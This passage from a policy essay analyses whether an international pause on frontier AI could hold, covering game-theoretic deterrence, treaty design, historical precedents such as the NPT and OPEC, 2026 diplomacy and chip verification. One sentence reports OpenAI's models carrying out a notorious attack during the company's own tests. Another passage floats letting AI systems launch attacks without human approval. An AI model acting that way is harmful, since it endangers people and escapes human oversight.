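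At the start of a pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and in theory surprisingly little monitoring is enough to deter it from trying. Monitors could detect a breakout at a rate of only 0.032 per month, which means they would take 31 months on average to discover one and would discover only 32% within the 12 months. This is enough because a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

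A cautious government might not find this good enough, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the highest rate of findings the two countries would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Holding that chance to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either would pay for. Gan also notes that a race remains possible under any agreement, since a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

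### Why time works against the agreement

Factories keep making chips during a pause, so in Gan's model each country's compute continues to double every six months while its AI's capability stays the same. The visible gap between leader and follower doesn't change, but a follower that breaks the pause later has more chips and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
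|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country. At month 18, both would still narrowly prefer the agreement, but from month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, they would prefer to race. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would refuse to pay for it.

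That date assumes the leader can restart as soon as it learns of a breakout. Some delay seems likely, because a company may lose staff or put its chips to other uses during a long pause. Cooperation ends at month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and at month 10.9 if it takes two. If the cost of monitoring doubles, no agreement is possible from the beginning.

Gan finds two ways to make the agreement last longer. Halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation last until month 31.8. The countries can also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let monitors check that too, which makes the agreement safer and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then gains a country less, both will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.4 months is enough, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

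Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than any of these figures. The 31.8-month figure results partly from Gan's example, in which the whole pause lasts 36 months. By month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the game no longer applies. In a 60-month pause, the same equations would support cooperation until about month 37 with half-price monitoring, or until about month 42 with matched safety research as well.

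Plan A changes the calculation in two ways. First, compute grows much more slowly during its pause than in Gan's example, where it quadruples every year. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the plan that puts growth in the late 2030s at between about 25% and 100% a year. Second, Plan A makes the two countries roughly equal, because they share a ceiling on capability and publish their research. A country that breaks out when it is level with its rival is ahead at once, so for equals Gan asks how far ahead the cheating country must get for its lead to be decisive.

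If the answer is as far as a country would get in the first 12 months of a full-speed race, cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4. With compute growing by about 60% a year, the middle of Plan A's range, Gan's formula gives about 31 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 69 months, longer than Plan A's pause. A five-year pause is therefore possible in the model, but it depends heavily on cheap monitoring and slow growth in the number of chips.

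### How much depends on the assumed values

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. Small changes to the payoffs greatly change the window the countries need. If an unanswered breakout were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2, 3.3 months would be enough. If it were worth 4, they would need 12.5 months, which is more than they have even at the start, so no agreement would be possible. Aarne and Petrie (2025) likewise argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that agreements between two parties are more stable when the first to defect gains less. Negotiators may therefore do as much good by making a breakout less rewarding as by making it easier to detect.

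A breakout by the follower may be worth much less than 3.2. In Gan's 36-month example, the overtaken leader still finishes first, so the shrinking window threatens the agreement only if even a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the follower can use it to gain a lasting military advantage. An outright breakout by the leader would still need deterring, and Gan simply assumes a 12-month window for that.

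The gain from cooperating is also uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a mutual pause of 24 months followed by a return to full speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on what the first very advanced AI can do about the next one. The large difference between the two cases comes partly from the follower's slower safety research.

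The game uses much lower risks than the simulations do. When Gan puts the simulated risks into it, a race from the start of the pause looks so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would keep pausing rather than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to resume racing is believable. Cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

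If the danger is much lower, both countries gain less from avoiding a race. With a 25% chance of catastrophe when one country develops at full speed, the leader would respond to a breakout from the first day, but cooperation lasts 0.1 months at the usual cost of monitoring and 5.3 months at half that cost. These results complicate the hope that frightening evidence will bring about a treaty. More fear makes governments willing to give up more for an agreement, but enough fear also makes them unwilling to carry out the threat that keeps the agreement in force.

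Cooperation also ends sooner if the follower relies more on its own research and less on copying. If the follower is still six months behind but does about twice as much of its own research as in the main example, cooperation ends at month 8. If it does about three times as much, cooperation ends at month 2.5.

Some of Gan's simplifications make agreement look easier than it would be. Gan assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, and counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn. Others make agreement look harder, such as the assumption that each country chooses only once. Real governments that expected to deal with each other for decades would have more to lose by cheating.

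### When many states have to agree

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore asks which agreements states would keep out of self-interest. Each country would like the others to hold back while it carries on, and both of Barrett's models suggest that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource being protected.

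Economists found the same problem in cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) considers a cartel that includes only some of an industry's identical firms. Firms outside the cartel sell at the higher price without cutting their output, so they always earn more than the members. Yet members don't always leave, because a firm that leaves and produces more lowers the price for everyone, including itself.

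A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that with a finite number of firms, some cartel always meets both conditions, but it can be very small. In their example, only a cartel of three is stable, however many other firms the industry has. The table applies their example to ten firms, with each firm's profit set at 100 when there is no cartel.

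| Firms in the cartel | Profit of a member | Profit of an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | – |

A firm that left the cartel of three would see its profit fall from 102.3 to 102.0, and an outsider that joined would see its profit fall from 104.7 to 104.2. No firm gains by joining or leaving, although the cartel does very little for anyone. A cartel of all ten firms would help its members most, with each earning 133.3, but it would also be the most tempting to leave, because a firm that left would earn 157.2.

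A pause works similarly. The states that hold back reduce a danger to everyone, while a free rider benefits from the added safety and keeps earning money from better AI. However, few states matter here, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) proves for a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. What counts as small depends on the problem, and three countries can be too many in one case while 200 are few enough in another.

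Leading states may have a stronger reason than others to join an agreement to pause AI development. If China left, the United States would probably restart at once, which would end the agreement and China's benefit from American restraint. That gives China a good reason to stay. If a country several years behind the frontier stayed out, the leaders would have no reason to restart. That country could keep developing AI and benefit from their restraint for years, until it came close enough to worry them. By then it would have its own laboratories and chips, and it would want more in exchange for stopping.

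Members might also stay if they think further ahead. A firm in d'Aspremont's model considers only what happens right after it leaves, not whether others will follow. The economists Kamijo and Nakanishi find that relatively large cartels can last if firms look ahead and the cartel can adjust its price to influence outsiders. A state that expected its own departure to start a general race would have less reason to leave, though it would have to be confident that other states reasoned the same way.

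Gan's game gives a rough idea of what side payments could do. In the main example the two countries share control equally, but a leader with a head start might well expect to win more. If the leader would win 60%, the follower gains less from avoiding a race and is more tempted to break out, so cooperation ends at month 2.9. If the leader pays the follower 0.12 for as long as the follower complies, both gain equally from the agreement, and by Gan's formulas cooperation lasts until about month 11. The leader gives up only about 7% of its own gain. Shared benefits, as in Chips for Peace, can therefore prolong cooperation considerably if members can stop them when somebody cheats.

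Trade penalties can have a similar effect. If the rest of the world imposed penalties worth 0.5 on any country that monitors caught cheating, a window of 5.4 months would be enough, and cooperation would last about as long as with matched safety research. The penalties would have to come on top of the restarted race, and a country whose breakout succeeded might be strong enough to ignore them. Penalties for staying out, such as those in the proposal to certify states, would make free riding less attractive, but both kinds of penalty are hard to impose on a large economy.

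### Leaving the agreement openly

A state can also leave openly, and it may hesitate to join an agreement it can't leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such an agreement should end. This involves both a relaxation condition, which sets when the parties may loosen the limits (for example, by raising a compute threshold), and a termination condition, which sets when the agreement ends.

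Finke looked at major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with criteria for deciding when its purpose has been achieved and it can lapse. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. Several let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many states still don't accept that it has left.

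It is hard to write a good condition for resuming AI development. An expert council could judge whether development had become safe, but governments may weigh unemployment, military balance and extinction differently from the council and from one another. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but somebody who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an accident. The accident record of today's models would also be weak evidence about more capable ones. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed.

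Finke therefore recommends that the limits apply for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the limits for two years or end the agreement. Governments can then sign without first settling the hardest question. But the government that most wants to resume gains leverage at the end, because it can refuse both the conditions and the extension. If compute grows as fast as Gan assumes, a follower would by then need only about a month to catch up with a frozen leader, so the talks would come when both sides had the most reason to fear a sudden breakout.

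A fixed end date has one advantage in Gan's model. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause doesn't have time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. With Gan's main numbers, a pause of just under 26 months would avoid the dangerous period, because the follower would run out of time to catch up just as the response window became too short. Extending the pause would bring the danger back, because compute would have kept growing.

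Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members with a longer notice period might restart too late. If no outsider could do this, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

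Under MIRI's stricter draft treaty, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and loses its large chip clusters. This protects members well from one another, but a state that wants to leave because of an outsider could end up with neither the chips nor the time to respond. In both designs, a state that wants to get ahead of its rivals has little reason to give notice, because an open withdrawal alerts everyone immediately, while a secret breakout gives its rivals only whatever warning the monitors provide.

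### Chips that build up during a pause

A breakout late in a long pause could also be far more dangerous than one at the start. Plan A lets companies keep adding chips while it holds back software progress, partly so that researchers can run larger models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder" because they would make AI development much faster if the agreement failed.

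Forethought estimates that the world's AI compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that runaway AI research would go about five times as fast with ten times as much compute. If the deal collapsed in 2033, such research would therefore go about 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures extrapolate far beyond anything researchers have observed, but even a much smaller increase would leave little time for negotiation.

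Banned algorithms would accumulate too, because researchers would publish them before governments forbade their use. A state that broke out of the agreement could apply all of them at once. By the 2030s, several countries would have enough chips and knowledge to do this, so each would have to worry about more rivals than it does today.

How much harm a failed Plan A could do depends on the risk without an agreement. Forethought notes that if AI was almost certain to destroy humanity anyway, a faster collapse would add little to the danger. If the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, a failed Plan A could make things much worse. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off by using up political support and the leaders' head start while chips accumulate. It still says a simple slowdown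 is probably better than nothing.

Plan A would deter cheating by letting each side disable or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that an attack would kill nobody and would be less likely to start a war. If an attack were certain, a country would gain very little by breaking the deal, and both would have good reason to comply.

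But Forethought doubts that a country would choose to attack after discovering a breakout. If the United States broke out and China destroyed American data centres, China could expect to lose its own in return. American companies might already have copied their best models and methods elsewhere, in which case they would keep part of their lead. Both countries would also still have older chips in storage, and the American advantage in chips would grow from less than two to one before the destruction to about ten to one after it. Attacking could therefore worsen China's position in the race that followed.

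To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and much of the country's automated industry. A government that hesitated for a few days would miss its chance. This again raises the problem of whether the threat is believable. In Gan's main example, a country responds to a breakout because restarting is better than waiting. In Plan A, responding would wreck a large part of both economies, so a government would do it only if it was still convinced that runaway AI research would be a disaster. That conviction might not last, since presidents and public opinion may change several times over ten years.

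Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

The other way to deal with the build-up is to stop it. A complete and permanent halt would do so, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that such a halt would eventually collapse, and that the danger from covert projects would grow the longer it lasted. Forethought proposes that the agreement freeze the number of chips but allow careful progress in software. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause only because its compute grows, so with a freeze the response window would be about as long in the fifth year as in the first.

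Freezing data centre construction while software progress continues has drawbacks. Software methods leak to covert projects much more easily than chips do, and better software may produce compact models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with the freeze. If the freeze turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more data centres, but they would find it very hard to tear down ones that were already earning money.

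## What past controls and present diplomacy suggest

Governments have tried before to control dangerous or valuable products by agreement. Four of these attempts show what an AI agreement would need: the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and OPEC's limits on oil production.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the country on a new United Nations commission, presented the offer as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace where the offer came from and why it failed.

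The Baruch Plan began as a report by consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who thought that inspections alone could not stop a country from making bombs. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every atomic activity with a military use. States could still run power stations with material from the authority. The authority's plants would be spread among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the plan collapsed. MAGIC, the single laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for AI, would have a similar monopoly.

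Baruch made the plan harsher. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for atomic violations, and punishment might include atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would hand over its bombs only in later stages. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain with two things the Americans didn't know about, its uranium deposits and the state of its research. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

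Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, and the veto would stay. In the final vote that December, ten countries voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. By mid-1946, the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal threat to Moscow.

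American officials also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two government science advisers had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and a month after the first American test.

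The country ahead in a technology has to give up something early if it wants others to accept joint control, and it has little reason to do so if it is confident of a long lead. Most estimates put the American lead in AI at well under a year, which ought to make agreement easier but also makes American officials more anxious to protect that lead.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what scholars have taken from this history, reports another lesson, drawn by the philosopher Toby Ord. The atomic project's main ideas leaked despite its secrecy. Ord expects the main ideas in AI to leak too, even under wartime security, with rivals so close behind that a developer who put off safety work until the last moment would have very little time for it. This is a reason to slow down earlier, or to reach an agreement with rivals first.

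AI differs from atomic energy in ways that mostly make control harder. In 1946 atomic energy had no proven commercial value and governments paid for all the work, whereas companies build AI and already sell it worldwide. Everybody had also seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima, but the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody. A more hopeful difference, noted by Zaidi and Dafoe, is that today's great powers know much more about each other than those of 1946 did.

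### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, more than any other arms agreement, according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The five parties that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they must not help other countries get any, and they promise to work towards disarmament. The rest give up nuclear weapons permanently. In return, they may use peaceful nuclear technology under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had the necessary agreements in force with 182 of them by May 2023.

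The NPT is almost the opposite of a frontier-only pause, because it restricts the followers and leaves the leaders free. Nobody catches up as long as it holds. A similar AI treaty would appeal to the leading countries for that reason, but it would not protect against an accident in a leading laboratory. The followers would also give up more than they do under the NPT, since going without advanced AI could hold back many more industries than going without nuclear weapons does.

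India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, according to NTI's *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024).

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Inspectors soon found signs of undeclared plutonium, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* reports that North Korea began cutting the inspectors' seals on 22 December 2002, ordered the inspectors out five days later, and announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

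The inspectors therefore did their job, but other governments failed to prevent the test, even though they had more than three years to act after the open break. In Gan's main example, the other side has at most 12 months to respond to an AI breakout before the breakout becomes decisive. A treaty that took six years to begin inspections and then left governments to improvise a response would be far too slow.

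The two-class bargain is also under strain. In May 2026 the parties' review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran, a member, was still keeping inspectors out of the nuclear sites that the United States had bombed in June 2025. Bombing data centres to enforce an AI treaty may also end the inspections that would show whether the attack worked.

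Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, points out that nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on particular materials found only in some places. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a data centre can use the same chips for a bank's fraud checks or for a forbidden training run. Checking which of these the chips are being used for may also reveal a good deal about the bank's business.

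### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Two of the treaty's provisions discouraged countries from staying out.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol, and later to stop selling the chemicals to them. The restrictions extended to some products that contained the chemicals. A country that wanted to export refrigerators therefore had a reason to join even if it cared little about the ozone layer. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would use market access in the same way.

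The other provision was a fund to cover the additional costs of poorer countries. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed in London to create the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

This is the most encouraging of the four precedents for a licensing body, particularly for winning over countries such as India that have no frontier laboratory to protect. But chemical companies could replace CFCs with other products, so complying cost them fairly little, whereas no other product does what the most advanced AI might do. Narrow systems, such as those for drug discovery, could do some of it, and payments might make up for some of the rest. However, a fund could not easily compensate a government for giving up what it sees as the chance to dominate the world.

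Trade restrictions also work best when a country outside the agreement needs what its members sell. China needed foreign markets and technology in 1991. It still buys foreign AI chips but is working hard to replace them, so the threat to withhold chips will probably weaken with time.

### OPEC

Five oil exporters founded OPEC in 1960, and in 1982 the group began to set production quotas for its members. Each member could earn more by quietly exceeding its quota, and many did. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, tried to support the price by itself, and by 1985 it had cut output to roughly a third of its level at the start of the decade. Then it gave up and raised production, and in 1986 the price fell by about half.

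Saudi Arabia's position in those years resembled that of an AI developer who pauses alone. It bore most of the cost while the others kept the benefit, and it eventually lost patience. Its return to the market punished the others, but such a threat is expensive to carry out, since Saudi Arabia suffered from the low price too. Members can also leave, as Angola did at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota.

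The comparison with oil producers understates how much a pause by the leading AI developer can slow others. Other oil producers did not need Saudi Arabia to show them how to pump oil, whereas a follower that copies the leader's models slows down when the leader stops. The comparison also understates the danger of cheating. Overproducing oil only lowers the price, and members can negotiate again the next year. If an AI developer secretly exceeds its limit and loses control of the resulting system, the others may have no chance to negotiate again.

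| Case | Commercial value | Who has to agree | Visibility of the work | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy in 1946 | Unproven | Chiefly two states | Large plants, hidden by Soviet secrecy | Follower caught up in four years |
| Nuclear weapons under the NPT | None for weapons, some for power stations | Five recognised holders and everyone else | Inspectors can measure the materials | Usually years to build a first bomb |
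| CFCs | Useful but replaceable | A few producers and many users | Scientists can measure the gases in the air | Replacement took years |
| OPEC oil | The main income of many members | A small group of exporters | Other countries can estimate exports | Output can rise within months |
| Advanced AI | Large, with no full substitute | Two leading states, several companies and many followers | Data centres are easy to see, but the work inside them is not | Followers are months behind |

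AI combines the hardest features of the other cases. It is commercially valuable, like oil, and its military uses are hard to separate from its civilian ones, as with atomic energy. It also changes faster than either, but the number of states that matter most is small.

### The September statement and the White House Accord

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the statement that asks United Nations members to explore a new institution for AI. Twenty countries and the European Union initially backed it. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. The United States, China, India, Britain, France and Japan were not among the early backers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week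 opens* (2026).

The signatories want companies to be required to test a model before deploying it, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge its risks. They want governments to share reports of serious accidents. The institution could set standards, enable verification, and call governments together when AI systems cross specified capability thresholds.

That is a long way from a licensing body. The statement is not binding, names no thresholds, and would not let the institution refuse permission to build a model. It also doesn't openly call for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. This presumably made it easier to sign. The signatories have at least asked for a place where states could later negotiate limits. But unless the two countries with most of the world's AI compute join, the leading developers would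 need to meet the institution's standards only if they want to sell to its members.

Later diplomacy has emphasized the benefits of AI as much as its dangers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, describes responsible development and reliable AI systems as "unprecedented drivers" of economic, scientific and social progress.

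The American government chose a voluntary arrangement with American companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord cannot be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord includes xAI, whose staff were missing from the employees' statement in July. It does not limit the speed of AI development or apply to anyone in China. The auditors could still be useful later, because a government that wanted to prove that its companies were showing restraint would need people inside them who could confirm it.

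### Why Washington objects to a halt

Trump has effectively rejected a moratorium. In the week of the September statement, he turned down any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". He sounded more flexible after meeting China's President Xi Jinping in November, telling Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). A halt to frontier AI development would almost certainly not meet that condition.

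Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the administration on these talks, objects that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If attackers keep getting better models, defenders probably need better ones too. However, OpenAI's models carried out the most notorious AI attack of 2026, during the company's own tests. Staying ahead does not protect a country from accidents in its own laboratories, and may make them more likely if it means hurrying.

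Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may be right about chips, but Chinese models trail American ones by months, and Groves was also judging industrial capacity when he dismissed the Soviet Union.

Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, and it has its own reasons to see a slowdown designed in America as containment. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that scholars have described a similar Soviet reaction to the Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

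### What the November talks produced

The two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported the plan at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the official texts side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about systems beyond human ability.

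The next exchange was due in November. Before it, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". In a more general account from China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

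VOA points out that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither VOA nor The Straits Times reports any shared testing methods or a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether the officials held their separate dialogue or the leaders' conversation took its place.

The understanding would be valuable if it kept a machine from starting a war. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, so a laboratory could comply with it fully while building superintelligence as fast as possible. Even for military use, it leaves open exactly which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on this, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

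### Which conditions are missing

Some of what an agreement needs already exists. Two governments could together cover most of the world's AI compute, and both say publicly that humans must stay in control. They have also promised each other a channel for incidents. Many other states want an institution, and the Montreal Protocol suggests that market access and money could persuade more to join.

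Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics seems to be in crisis. AI may meet the first condition, but the second is more doubtful, because the incidents of 2026 have alarmed people without convincing the leading governments that ordinary competition has failed. Support for control in 1946 was also often shallow. Some American politicians favoured it only while it required no real compromise, and the same may be true of those making declarations in 2026.

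The main obstacle is that no leading government would rather share control than win. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". In Gan's game, a government that believes this places a very high value on an unanswered breakout, and if that value is high enough, no agreement can last. The American and Chinese governments also haven't found an order of concessions that both could accept. The Americans would want to inspect Chinese data centres before giving up any of their lead, and the Chinese would want relief from chip controls before allowing inspections. Baruch and the Soviet Union never resolved a similar disagreement.

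Further declarations would be weak evidence of change, because governments give up almost nothing by making them. It would be stronger evidence if either government used the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident before journalists found out. A signed agreement that specified a limit on training, even a very high one, would be better still, especially if both governments declared their largest training runs in advance.

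Governments can also act before there is a treaty. Aguirre wants every country to require licences before companies develop or release advanced AI, and to shut out companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. If Congress passed such a law, China would have some reason to believe that an American president could deliver what he promised. The clearest sign of a change in Washington would be an offer to relax particular chip controls in return for inspections in China, because the United States would be giving up part of its advantage to get an agreement.

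## Whether violations could be detected and stopped

Inspections in China would be worth a concession only if inspectors could find a breakout and somebody could then stop it. In North Korea, inspectors found signs of cheating, but governments failed to act in time. A government that was ready to act could also fail if it never learned about the project.

Much of the technical work on AI verification comes from people who want an agreement, including several at MIRI, though they are fairly open about what does not work yet. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split detection into three tasks: tracking new GPUs (the type of chip on which most AI runs) from the factory, finding those that already exist, and checking that those in known data centres are not used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first, as the amount of compute needed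 for a violation shrinks.

### Following the chips

New chips are easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Besides the bottlenecks at TSMC and ASML, only three firms produce the fast memory that AI chips need. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip at these factories and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

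Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year. Inspectors would visit each data centre, look for a random sample of the registered chips, and leave cameras to make sure nobody moved them. The sample can be small, because if 5% of the chips were missing, a random check of 60 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time, however large the site was. None of this needs new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

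A chip could also report its own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which trusted servers in known places send the chip a signal and the chip returns a coded proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. But anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make another device reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand a determined state and expect secure ones to take at least two years.

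The United States is already building parts of this system for its own purposes. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that give Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Exporters must keep records of how the data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires chip factories to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not cleared the designer, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

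A proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on advanced chips and make manufacturers report suspected diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

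These measures are meant to keep chips from China, and they give China no information about what American chips are doing. Beijing would hardly trust location reports that American-designed chips send to American servers. Chips also still reach China despite the present controls. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips did so in three months, enough to buy more than 30,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

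### What known chips were used for

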